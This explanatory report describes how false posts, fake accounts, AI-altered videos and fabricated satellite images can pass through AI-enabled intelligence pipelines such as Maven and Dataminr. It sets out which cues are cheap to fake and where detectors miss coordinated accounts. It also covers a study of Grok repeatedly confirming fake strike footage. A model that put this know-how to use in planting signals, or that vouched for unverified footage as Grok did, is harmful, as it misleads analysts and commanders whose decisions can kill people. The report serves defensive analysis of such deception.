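# Manipulating open-source and sensor data to mislead AI-enabled intelligence analysis

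## How automated intelligence analysis works and where false data enters

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information, such as news reports, social media posts, maps, commercial satellite images, and the radio signals that ships and aircraft broadcast to report their positions. The official US definition, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's 2024–2026 strategy *The INT of First Resort*, adds that the material must meet a specific intelligence need. For example, a publicly available holiday photo becomes OSINT when an analyst uses it to establish that a bridge was still standing on a particular day.

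There is far more of this material than people can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar as saying in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Armed forces and intelligence agencies therefore use an analysis pipeline, a chain of software steps that turns raw data into a finding for an analyst or commander.

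An adversary can add a planted signal to open sources, which is a false item placed in a feed so that an opponent's analysis will pick it up. ODNI told the agencies to monitor the validity of open-source data and its provenance, meaning where an item came from and what has happened to it since. In the same strategy, it asked them to share the data they buy to avoid paying for it twice. However, sharing a feed also means that one false item in it can reach many agencies at once.

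### The systems in use

The best-documented pipeline of this kind is Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, at first using computer vision to find objects in drone video. The broader Maven Smart System followed in 2021 and pulls classified and public data into one searchable database. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025), a staff officer can use it to look up a friendly unit's supplies, targeting data on an adversary, or social media reports of local unrest. The version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited by CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown.

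Palantir, the company that builds the system, calls the structure of such a database an ontology. Software turns table rows, messages and image detections into objects (a vehicle, a unit, a railway station), gives each object properties such as type, position and time, and links it to other objects. The map, the search box and the language model can then work from the same objects. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision software and find patterns in them over time. Finer detail about assistants that answer questions or tools that analyse uploaded documents comes mostly from Palantir, through unpublished documentation that CSIS reviewed and through demonstrations. One demonstration showed features that the company was still planning in 2023.

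Accounts of Maven's role in the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, differ in how much they claim. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools were sifting vast amounts of data in seconds and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. He did not name a system, and DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) says only that Maven was reportedly used. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was more specific, though he was speaking at Palantir's own conference. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Stanley described Maven as combining radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. CSIS credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in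 the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before it. The count agrees with the one in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The tenfold increase is harder to check because, as CSIS itself notes, precise data from before Maven are not public.

NATO bought its own version in March 2025. NATO (2026) announced that it had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and was accredited for the alliance's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the task force responsible for it, said in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that it had more than 10,000 users. Adamowski (2026) reported at the end of November in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland had since signed a contract for the software.

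Dataminr is an American company whose software watches public channels and sends alerts. Its sales claims need to be separated from official statements. In 2026 the Pentagon awarded the company a $318 million contract, running to June 2031, for work described in the announcement as "situational awareness, force protection, and indications and warnings on global events". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards $318M contract for Dataminr alerting services technology* also quotes the Air Force's request to bidders for a commercial subscription service that evaluates public information, detects events as they develop, and alerts users according to the areas and topics they have chosen.

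The claims about what Dataminr's product achieves come from the company itself. Its chief executive, Ted Bailey, said that the newest version, with "intel agents" that scan for information, synthesise it and brief the customer, was about to go live throughout NATO's Maven. Breaking Defense's *Dataminr AI tech to go live on NATO Maven system* gives no other source for that. Bailey also said that Dataminr's system alerted users to the first strikes on Iran at 1:12 a.m., three minutes before the start time that Central Command later gave for the operation. If so, the alert was very fast, but no official announcement could yet have confirmed it.

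Osiris is the CIA's tool for open sources. It uses a language model to summarise large volumes of OSINT and lets officers question the material through a chatbot, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* by Ewbank, who was the agency's deputy director for digital innovation until early 2024. Ewbank stresses that Osiris does not produce analytic products and only helps specialists make sense of the material.

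In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments and compare drafts against the agency's standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) also reports him saying that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human was involved in writing it, a stronger claim than the one Defense One attributes to Ellis.

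### One post about tanks

Suppose someone posts a phone picture of tanks on railway flatcars, with a caption naming a station. The public accounts of Maven, Dataminr and Osiris describe no case in which a planted post got all the way from a feed to a military decision, so the route below is an inference from how officials and vendors describe the software.

In the first step, collection, a program copies new items from the platforms and channels it covers. Dataminr says that its collection spans 150 languages as well as images, video and sound, and that it includes transponder signals from ships (the Automatic Identification System, or AIS) and aircraft (an equivalent called ADS-B). To enter at this stage, false data only needs to appear in a place the software already covers, and nobody has to believe it. Customers add channels so that they miss less, but each new channel is another place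 where false data can be planted.

At the filtering stage, the software translates and transcribes items, scores each one for relevance and drops most of them. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said that in the Iran campaign AI supported the initial screening of incoming data, while human analysts concentrated on higher-level analysis and verification. His account appears in the Bloomberg story, which Jewish World Review's *War games* carries at greater length. To get through the filter, the false post has to resemble what the user asked for, and a post about armour near a border usually will. The filter can also drop a true post about real tanks, an error that gets less attention, and the analyst then has no reason to know that the post existed.

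Next the software extracts facts. *Knowledge Base Population* (2024), a paper from the research organisation MITRE, describes using programs to find important facts about people, places and things in text and write them into a structured database, because there are too many for people to review by hand. For the post, that means recognising "tank" in the picture, matching the caption to one particular station (several towns may share the name), and attaching a time. For these programs to read a planted signal, its name has to match an entry and the vision software has to label its object correctly.

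This step probably loses the most information. The system passes on a record such as "armoured vehicles, about twenty, this station, Tuesday morning". It leaves out the caption's joking tone, the fact that the account is three days old, and the shadow that falls the wrong way, unless designers have added fields for them. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI for NATO's Maven task force, told SIGNAL Media that a tag in a commercial image's metadata can keep the image from ever appearing in a targeting workflow, and that such controls are cryptographically bound to the data. A record could carry an "unverified" tag in the same way. The binding protects the tag from tampering but doesn't show whether the vehicles were at the station.

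The next step is data fusion, which combines reports from several sources or sensors into one estimate. The software must decide whether the record describes a new unit or one already in the database whose position should be updated. A false record is more likely to be accepted if no other source contradicts it. A satellite image of empty sidings from the same morning would be strong evidence against it, but an image in which cloud hid the station would not. The false record is even more likely to be accepted if other reports appear to support it, and Dataminr says that its agents search by themselves for "corroborating data" as an event unfolds. Agreement between reports is evidence only if their sources are independent, meaning that their errors have no common cause. A system that loses track of where reports originated can count one claim several times.

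At the summary step, a language model reduces hundreds or thousands of records to a few paragraphs. A false record has to seem important to be included, and it looks more certain if the model drops a qualifier, since "one unconfirmed post shows" can turn into "armour is arriving". ODNI's strategy lists inaccuracies and hallucinations among the risks of generative AI in this work, so a summary can also contain errors that no adversary planted. Ewbank's specialist, who uses Osiris as a starting point, can open the original post, but someone who receives a finished draft is less likely to do so.

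The last step is a decision. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the version of Maven that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed. The software highlights images for intelligence analysts, then passes the work to the people who choose targets, to the firing units, and back to analysts who assess the damage. *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes Palantir representatives as saying that parts of this process can run automatically to the point where a person approves the target and the system connects everything from sensor to weapon. False data must still deceive that person, and whether it does depends largely on how long the person has to decide. The 18th Airborne matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hope for a thousand decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing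 a target, which would leave 72 seconds per decision if 20 people shared the work evenly.

An error can get through this last check even when no adversary planted it. On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that US intelligence maps still did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had long been a school. It is unclear whether AI played a part. The same assessment referred to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, while officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the more likely cause. A false record planted by an adversary would go through the same checks as the outdated map entry.

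### What changes when the target is software

Students of military deception had words for most of this long before the software existed. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of the subject, divided deception in 1982 into hiding the real and showing the false. Nets over real tanks hide; inflatable tanks in a field show. Most operations need some of both, since a false army in the north persuades nobody while the real one is in plain view in the south. In the same year Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig drew a line by the effect on the victim. One kind of deception creates doubt: it adds plausible possibilities until the opponent delays, or spreads its forces to cover them all. The other kind removes doubt, by making one wrong possibility so convincing that the opponent acts on it with confidence. (The Soviet and Russian theory of reflexive control goes a step beyond belief and aims at the choice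 that the opponent will make.)

Hiding gets harder as a pipeline takes in more feeds, because a tank battalion must leave no telling trace in any of them. Showing gets easier to begin, because a false item needs to enter through only one. Of Daniel and Herbig's two aims, creating doubt is less demanding than creating a confident wrong belief. Confusing items succeed once they take up attention or lower confidence, which can happen early in the chain. A confident wrong belief requires a story that is still coherent after all six steps.

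A deceiver targeting human analysts first had to get them to notice the false evidence. In the Second World War, the Allies put dummy equipment where German reconnaissance might photograph it and passed reports through double agents whom the Germans trusted. Software that takes in everything in its feeds removes this problem, even for a post with four views. But the software also takes in the contrary evidence. It can compare a careless fake that a busy analyst might have accepted with an image archive that no analyst would have had time to search, and the comparison can expose the fake.

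Software also applies the same rules to the same input. An analyst may find the week's twentieth picture of tanks suspicious for reasons that are hard to put into words, but a classifier with a fixed threshold gives the picture the same score every time. An adversary who has worked out the rule can therefore rely on it, and a commercial product with many customers offers more chances to work it out. That knowledge would go out of date about as fast as the software is revised. Probasco found that the 18th Airborne and its developers revised their software in 90-day cycles, and that soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse in changed weather worked with the developers to improve it.

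An analyst can check a claim outside the data by telephoning the railway, asking a colleague who knows the town, or considering who gains from the post. An automated pipeline has only its feeds, and this is the hardest difference to engineer away. Agents that search for corroboration are an improvement on taking one post at face value, but Dataminr says its agents search public information, where whoever planted the first post can plant more. A better check is a sensor that the adversary cannot write to, or can deceive only with much greater difficulty. Maven's mix of classified and public data should be an advantage here, as long as the database records which feed each object came from.

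## False posts, accounts and locations in social media monitoring

Social media is the easiest feed in an analysis pipeline to add to, because anyone can open an account and post. Monitoring software therefore tends to give little weight to one post from an unknown account and looks for bursts of posts instead. It tracks how often a word or place name normally appears and raises an alert when the count jumps far above that level. If ten posts an hour usually mention a town and three hundred suddenly do, something has probably happened there.

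In the classic demonstration, *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users*, Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo (2010) trained a classifier to pick out tweets by people feeling a tremor, and treated each person as a sensor. They detected 96% of the earthquakes that Japan's meteorological agency rated at intensity 3 or above. In their model, each report had about a 35% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that *n* reports are all false is 0.35ⁿ, or about 0.5% for five reports. That figure holds only if the reports come from five people who don't copy one another. If one person runs all five accounts, the software still calculates 0.5%, although it has really received only one report, from someone who may be lying.

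Witnesses to the same event choose different words, so many systems also group posts by meaning. The software turns each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for posts with similar meanings, and then looks for dense groups. A new group that grows quickly is treated as a possible event. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* used a clustering tool of this kind, BERTopic, together with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort posts from suspected Iranian disinformation accounts on Bluesky into three themes, one of which was that Israel had chosen the war. The researchers already suspected these accounts. Clustering alone does not identify false posts, because it groups them and their copies with true reports on the same subject.

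The software then has to work out a location for the post. A few posts carry coordinates from the phone. For the rest, it can use a tag the user picked, the location in the user's profile, place names in the text, or the scenery in a picture. Finding a location from scenery is called geolocation. An analyst or a program matches buildings, road junctions and ridgelines with satellite images until only one spot fits. Finally, many systems score the account by its age, its followers, its verification badge and whether its earlier reports proved accurate.

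### What each cue costs to fake

Tags, text and profile fields are easy to falsify. In June 2025 an account with a verification badge posed as Sahar Emami, an Iranian television presenter whose broadcast an Israeli attack had interrupted. Alt News' *Identifying an impostor* reports that the profile first gave its location as Georgia, USA, and later as Iran. A program that used only the current profile would have placed the author in Iran after that edit, though saved copies of the profile would have given good reason to doubt it. DFRAC's *Not From Tehran* describes a larger group of X accounts that posed as Iranian, some of them apparently run from Pakistan. Extra accounts and verification badges are cheap, and X has sold the badges since soon after Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022.

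An account's history takes more effort to fake, but its age is a poor measure of that history. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) describes 37 linked X accounts, all created in 2023 and almost all silent until January 2025. Those accounts would have passed a simple age check. Years of ordinary posts, with replies from people who evidently know the account holder, are much harder to produce.

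Scenery that matches the terrain used to be hard to fake because it required footage of the right place. Posts from many uninvolved witnesses are probably the hardest thing to fake. A real explosion in a city prompts complaints about broken windows, pictures from several angles and questions from worried relatives, all from people with no link to one another. The absence of such posts is a good reason to doubt a claimed explosion in central Kyiv, but a much weaker one in a front-line village where most residents have left and the phone network is down.

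### The false Associated Press tweet of April 2013

An adversary who lacks an account with a long history can steal one. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account, which had nearly 2 million followers, and falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. In 2016 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three current or former members of the group (*Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*).

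The fall cut the value of the S&P 500 share index by $136.5 billion, according to Karppi and Crawford's *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an academic study of the episode. Only press accounts give the timing. The most exact is *Syrian hackers claim AP hack that tipped stock market by $136 billion*, a *Washington Post* story that survives in a 2024 repost. In its account, the Dow Jones index began to drop at 1:08, fell about 150 points (1%), steadied at 1:10 as word spread that the tweet was false, and was almost back to its old level by 1:13. WYSU's *AP Twitter Account Hacked, Tweet About Obama Shakes Market* (2013) reports a fall of about 130 points and an index firmly up on the day by 1:45.

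Automated trading very likely made the fall faster and deeper, but it isn't safe to claim more than that. People often cite the case as proof that a tweet misled trading programs. By 2013 some trading firms ran programs that read news and Twitter and traded on what they found, and the speed of the fall points to them. But human traders saw the tweet too, and some of them panicked. Karppi and Crawford warn that the event's speed and the algorithms' secrecy make it difficult to establish what caused what. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, notes that the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted nearly this sequence about a year earlier: a fake story planted by hackers, Twitter bots to repeat it, and a crash.

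The market recovered quickly because the claim was easy to check. The White House is full of reporters, and the Associated Press could disown the tweet within minutes. Almost nobody can check a claim about a village on a closed front line that quickly. A commander also can't recall a missile fired in error, whereas a trader who sold at 1:09 could buy back at 1:13 and take a loss.

### AI-made videos of captured towns

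The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group, publishes maps of which side holds which parts of Ukraine. For years, footage of soldiers with a flag in an identifiable street was good evidence for these maps. Since at least September 2025, small groups of Russian soldiers have exploited this by slipping into villages that Russia did not hold and raising a flag on camera. ISW responded by adding a separate map layer for infiltration, which it distinguishes from verified advances and from control.

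In 2026 some units stopped sending soldiers and appear to have used AI-altered videos instead. ISW's study *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) counts at least 35 videos between 1 June and 30 August that ISW suspects were altered with AI: eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software identified at least ten of them as altered with high confidence, and linked the altered footage to the video generators Sora, from OpenAI, and Seedance, from ByteDance. ISW dates the first video to 11 June, but UNITED24 Media's *Russia turns to AI-made victory videos as battlefield gains in Ukraine stall* quotes an ISW assessment from 11 May that describes such footage.

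The makers of these fakes insert a soldier and a flag into genuine footage of a settlement. Geolocation can then confirm that the footage shows the village, but not that the soldier was ever there. Several Russian military bloggers even attached maps to help viewers find the spot. ISW concludes that analysts now have to examine the figures and flags more closely, because further work on the location won't expose the fake.

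So far, visual errors have exposed many of the videos as fake. In a clip from 27 July, supposedly filmed on the edge of Bilyi Kolodyaz in Kharkiv Oblast, the soldier is far too tall and then vanishes. In another, from August, a flag melts into a roof. *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) recounts a more prominent case, which the *Financial Times* reported on 9 November. Russia's Defence Ministry had circulated a video of a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillya, a town whose capture Vladimir Putin had announced. Ruslan Leviev, head of the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, noticed that the flag suddenly changes position, as though its opposite edge were now attached to the pole. He said that neither compression nor a sensor fault could explain this.

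Other evidence counted against the videos. One blogger credited Russia's 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade with seizing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. Ukrainian troops were still defending Dobropillya nearly three weeks after Putin's announcement. Pro-war Russian bloggers also doubted the videos and mocked the units for their crude work.

The count of 35 is biased because it is less likely to include videos without visible faults, and ISW itself thinks the true number is higher. ISW also reports that the software sometimes misses alterations that a trained observer can see, and that newer fakes increasingly get past it. In *You Can't Spell PAI Without AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Kelly Ihme of the US Army War College points out that the software can also label real photographs as fakes, which would lead an analyst to discard a true report. The fakes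 are no longer limited to flags. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes a clip from 15 November, supposedly of an artillery strike in Druzhkivka, that ISW cites as AI-altered.

ISW's study describes no case in which the videos led it to move the front line on its map, and it assessed that most of the settlements in question were still under Ukrainian control on 31 August. There is better evidence of confusion on the Russian side. A source told the *Financial Times* that a claimed capture is reported from colonel to general to the General Staff and on to Putin, and that new orders then assume Russian troops hold ground they have already left. According to Pressorg24's *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине*, a Russian-language summary of the same story, Putin said in September that his forces had taken 6,500 square kilometres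 since the start of the year. Open-source analysts put the gain at 1,500 square kilometres at most, and ISW's net figure for January to October, after Ukrainian counterattacks, was 119.

The Russian army has long inflated its reports, and a false report can come before any video, so that gap can't simply be attributed to the videos. RBC-Ukraine (2026) quotes a Ukrainian corps commander, Oleksandr Bakulin, as saying that Russian officers had already reported the capture of Kostyantynivka and were then looking for evidence to support it. ISW describes the videos mainly as the work of individual units and bloggers, some of whom may have wanted to satisfy superiors who had set deadlines. It also calls them part of a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. Both descriptions could be true if the ministry repeats whatever useful material the units send up. At least four suspect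 videos of Kostyantynivka appeared on 3 and 4 July, and on 4 July, according to a Kremlin aide, Putin stressed the town's capture in a call with President Trump. It is not known whether that affected American policy.

Some Russian commanders seem to have taken the fakes seriously. In July, a Russian channel claimed that the head of the Northern Grouping of Forces had dismissed a regimental commander and a battalion commander over the Bilyi Kolodyaz clip. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) describes a second reported dismissal, near Dobropillya, which ISW treats as unconfirmed.

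People reached all of these verdicts by studying the clips. There is no public record of what an automated pipeline extracted from them. The fact-extraction step would probably have produced something like "Russian infantry, flag, Bilyi Kolodyaz, 27 July", which gives the correct place but includes a soldier who was never there.

### Accounts that pose as analysts

A busy analyst can save time by following people who have already done the geolocation, and impostors take advantage of this. After Iran launched drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies online manipulation, found nearly three dozen false, misleading or AI-generated images and videos of the attack. Together they drew over 37 million views on X within hours. Space Daily's *Digital 'sleuths' fuel misinformation after Iran strikes* reports that accounts with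 "OSINT" or a similar label helped spread such material. Several shared a July 2023 clip of people ducking for cover in the Israeli town of Sderot.

Many of the people running these accounts wanted money or attention, and some had bought verification badges, which increased their reach. Their motives make the accounts unreliable sources even when no state is behind them. A state can also hide among such accounts, as ISD's Isabelle Frances-Wright pointed out. Eliot Higgins of the investigative group Bellingcat suggested, as a rule of thumb, that an account less than two years old with "OSINT" in its name generally belongs to a poseur. The rule would wrongly exclude some honest newcomers, and an impostor can defeat it by waiting. Many serious researchers now avoid the "OSINT" label.

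The problem has grown since then. Ihme describes AI-generated accounts that pose as open-source analysts and often keep their verified status. During the 2026 war with Iran, Dawn carried an AFP report of impostor analysts who appeared to undermine credible investigators, alongside a wave of fake satellite images. Such accounts can do more damage in a pipeline than other accounts that post false claims, because a program that extracts facts may store a claim labelled "geolocated and confirmed" as already checked. A genuine investigator usually links to the original footage and shows the matching landmarks, so that others can repeat the work. Others can detect the recycled Sderot clip this way, but not a soldier inserted into real footage of the right village.

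### Finding coordinated accounts

Running hundreds of accounts one at a time is slow, so operators reuse text, pictures and schedules. Detection software looks for this reuse by counting how often each pair of accounts posted the same link, the same string of hashtags or nearly the same sentence within a short time. If a pair matches more often than chance would explain, the software connects the two accounts in a network. Densely connected groups are candidates for further investigation.

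Several weak cues together suggest that the 37 accounts Citizen Lab investigated were connected. They posted during the same hours of the day, through Twitter's web version, which is less common than its phone apps. They used stolen profile pictures that hid the person's face or identity, and they shared identical strings of hashtags. Many honest people do one of these things, but 37 unconnected people are very unlikely to do all of them. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* found that in two pro-Iran networks on X, at least 80% of reposts came from other accounts in the same network. The accounts in each network also had similar names and stated locations, and had obtained their badges at similar times.

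A detector can be accurate on a narrow task and still flag more real people than fakes, because fakes are rare among the accounts a monitoring system covers. Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, trained a classifier to recognise accounts that take part in coordinated replies to a chosen target. Given one such account and one ordinary account, it ranked the attacking account higher 97% of the time. But suppose a system monitors a million accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts. It would flag 900 fakes and almost 10,000 real people, some of whom may be the witnesses an analyst most needs. Investigations of live networks can't establish what share of the fake accounts they missed, because only the operator knows how many there were.

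Language models make it harder to spot false accounts by their repeated wording, because an operator can now have each account describe the same invented event in different words, with its own spelling mistakes and interests. *Anatomy of an AI-Powered Malicious Social Botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) studied an early example, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer found the network because some accounts had carelessly posted ChatGPT's refusal messages. The best available detectors of machine-written text could not distinguish the accounts from human ones, but the accounts' reposts and replies to one another still exposed them.

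That remaining cue is better suited to detecting propaganda than to detecting deception of an intelligence service. A propagandist needs an audience, and having accounts promote one another is an easy way to get one, whereas a planted signal only has to reach the software that collects it. If twelve accounts never interacted and each mentioned tanks at the same station in different words, most of these methods would count them as twelve independent witnesses. The platform might still see a shared device, payment card or network address, but an outside customer who buys only the public posts would not.

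## Fabricated satellite and strike imagery

If one person writes twelve false posts about tanks at a station, a satellite image of empty sidings can still expose them. In NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), the Bellingcat researcher Jake Godin calls satellite imagery "kind of a safe bet" for checking events. Companies or institutions usually control the images, and a camera hundreds of miles up is hard to imitate. That reasoning holds for an image that comes straight from the satellite operator, but not for a copy on social media, which anyone could have edited. In DW's *Fact check* (2026), the open-source analyst Brady Africk points out that many people assume satellite images are hard to fake because they are complicated to capture.

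### Four kinds of false image

The easiest fake to make is a real image with a false date or place, because it needs only a new caption. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online, often exposes it. X users linked a video of an explosion to the war in Iran, but PolitiFact (2026) used this method to trace it to a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China, in 2015. If no earlier copy is online, an analyst can check the date by comparing the scene with dated satellite images. A picture that shows a building that came down in 2024 can't have been taken in 2026. An analyst can expose a false place by geolocating the image.

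Other forgers take a real image of the right place and add smoke, craters or collapsed roofs. Geolocation confirms the location shown in these fakes, just as it confirmed the villages in the Russian flag videos. To expose one, an analyst has to find the original image or get a new image of the same site. If the analyst finds the original, details that should differ between two dates, such as cars and shadows, will match those in the fake.

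A wholly generated image has no original to find, so the best check is to compare its layout with real images of the place it supposedly shows. A generator that invents a whole town seldom puts every street in the right place. A close-up of a burning building has no layout to compare, so the analyst relies on visual errors, a watermark if the generator added one, and whether anyone else recorded the event.

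Footage from a video game or flight simulator avoids many of the errors that reveal AI video, such as soldiers merging into one another, because a game engine tracks its objects. Terrain that matches no real place, smoke that repeats exactly, or an earlier upload by a player can reveal that the footage came from a game. In June 2025 a TikTok clip that seemed to show air defences shooting down an Israeli F-35 drew about 21 million views. BBC reporters traced it to a flight simulator.

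### The fighting of May and June 2025

DW and Dawn both report that fake satellite images appeared after the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, but neither describes one in detail. Clips from the military simulation game Arma 3 also circulated as combat footage.

Much more evidence survives from the war between Israel and Iran the following month. BGR's *Israel-Iran Conflict Sees Massive Surge In Fake, AI-Generated Content* cites a BBC count of more than 100 million views for three AI-made videos. A view means only that a video appeared on a screen, so the count doesn't measure how many people believed the videos.

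Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* collects findings from fact-checkers who exposed several of the fakes through visual errors. One video, viewed 2.1 million times, showed missiles leaving a mountain cave, but the rocks moved. In another, of wrecked aircraft at an Israeli airport, windows floated in the air where the fuselage had holes, and one ambulance drove through the frame twice in the same position.

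Better software will remove errors like these, but it can't change when a video first appeared or what other copies of it show. After American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites on the night before 22 June, a video circulated that supposedly showed the result. An earlier copy dated from 18 June, and its creator had labelled it as AI. Another clip, of missiles hitting a building in Tel Aviv, circulated in a cropped version, while other copies still carried the logo of Google's video generator Veo. An earlier edition of Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes an image with a caption saying that Iran had launched missiles at Israel. The image, which reached 4.5 million views, appeared when nobody had yet confirmed any missile strike.

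Old footage also circulated, including a TikTok video presented as "the largest attack on Israel in history" that showed the American bombing of Baghdad in 2003. A professional news crew had shot the original, and someone had apparently added the voices of shocked bystanders.

Eurovision's journalists estimate that they have about 30 minutes after a major event before recycled videos outnumber genuine ones, and they say this window is shrinking. An automated alert issued in the first minutes therefore draws on a smaller share of recycled footage than an automated summary of the whole day, but there is also less evidence to check the early footage against.

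### Grok as a fact-checker

During the same war, many people on X asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether images were real. Their questions amount to a large, unplanned test of how a language model judges strike footage. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, examined the answers in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Grok published about 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June. DFRLab used another model, GPT-4.1, to pick out nearly 130,000 posts about the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

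One AI-generated video in the study showed a ruined airport, which its uploader presented as Tel Aviv's. The video had 6.8 million views, and users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 answers. At first, 31% of the answers confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, or 34% including answers that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the same claim within a minute. It also reported that the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, but the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

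Grok's answers improved when a community note, a correction written by X users, appeared under the post. The note was visible by 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some later answers still called the footage real. The improvement therefore depended on people who had already identified the video as fake. Planted material that nobody has yet debunked has no such note, and an adversary could also try to plant false corrections.

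Grok's errors on another video are harder to guard against. When asked about AI-generated footage of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it repeatedly judged the scene authentic and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had correctly reported events in the war, but their reports didn't show whether this clip was real. Software that searches for corroboration can make the same mistake whenever a forger fakes an image of something plausible or something that really happened.

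Grok did better on a claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently said that it could not verify this. The claim was in text, which may have made it easier to assess than an image.

The study covers one chatbot over four days, and its percentages come from one video. Later reports suggest that the problem persisted. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes a video of an Israeli strike in Gaza that pro-government Iranian accounts presented as destruction in Israel, and that Grok placed in Tehran. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began routinely testing Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT in February 2026 and found that some of them wrongly attributed pictures and footage to Iran or Israel. These were public chatbots, so the results don't give an error rate for any military tool.

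### The war with Iran in 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 brought many more fakes. The *New York Times* identified over 110 distinct AI-generated images and videos in the war's first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Many looked like action films, with mushroom clouds and glowing missiles, whereas people usually film real strikes at night and from a distance. In March, BBC Verify reported that the AI videos and fabricated satellite images it had found had hundreds of millions of views in total, and that creators were earning money from them.

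The best-documented fake satellite image came from the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper with links to the Iranian state. It posted "before" and "after" pictures of what it said was an American radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian drone. DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025, which shows a US naval base in Bahrain. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape, but a row of cars was in exactly the same place as in the genuine image, taken more than a year before the supposed strike. The post drew over 950,000 views.

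Iran really had attacked that base, and genuine images from Planet Labs and Airbus later showed damage there, though it differed from the damage in the fake. A database entry reading only "US base in Bahrain, damaged" would have been correct only by chance. An entry saying the strike had destroyed this radar would have been false, and the true reports of an attack would have made it look more credible.

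Other forgers impersonated MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images and publishes on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat. An X account with the company's logo, created in January and supposedly based in "Chinatown, Portland", posted a black-and-white image of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery in flames. The tanks matched real ones on Google Earth, but the smoke plumes were all at nearly the same stage because someone had copied one plume several times. Software that rates sources by name would have overestimated the image's reliability.

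One fake image purported to show that Israeli and American jets had bombed a decoy, the painted outline of an aircraft, while Iran moved its real planes elsewhere. Dawn reports that garbled coordinates in the image revealed it was fake, and that AFP found a Google AI watermark in it. An analyst who believed the image would probably have doubted genuine strikes.

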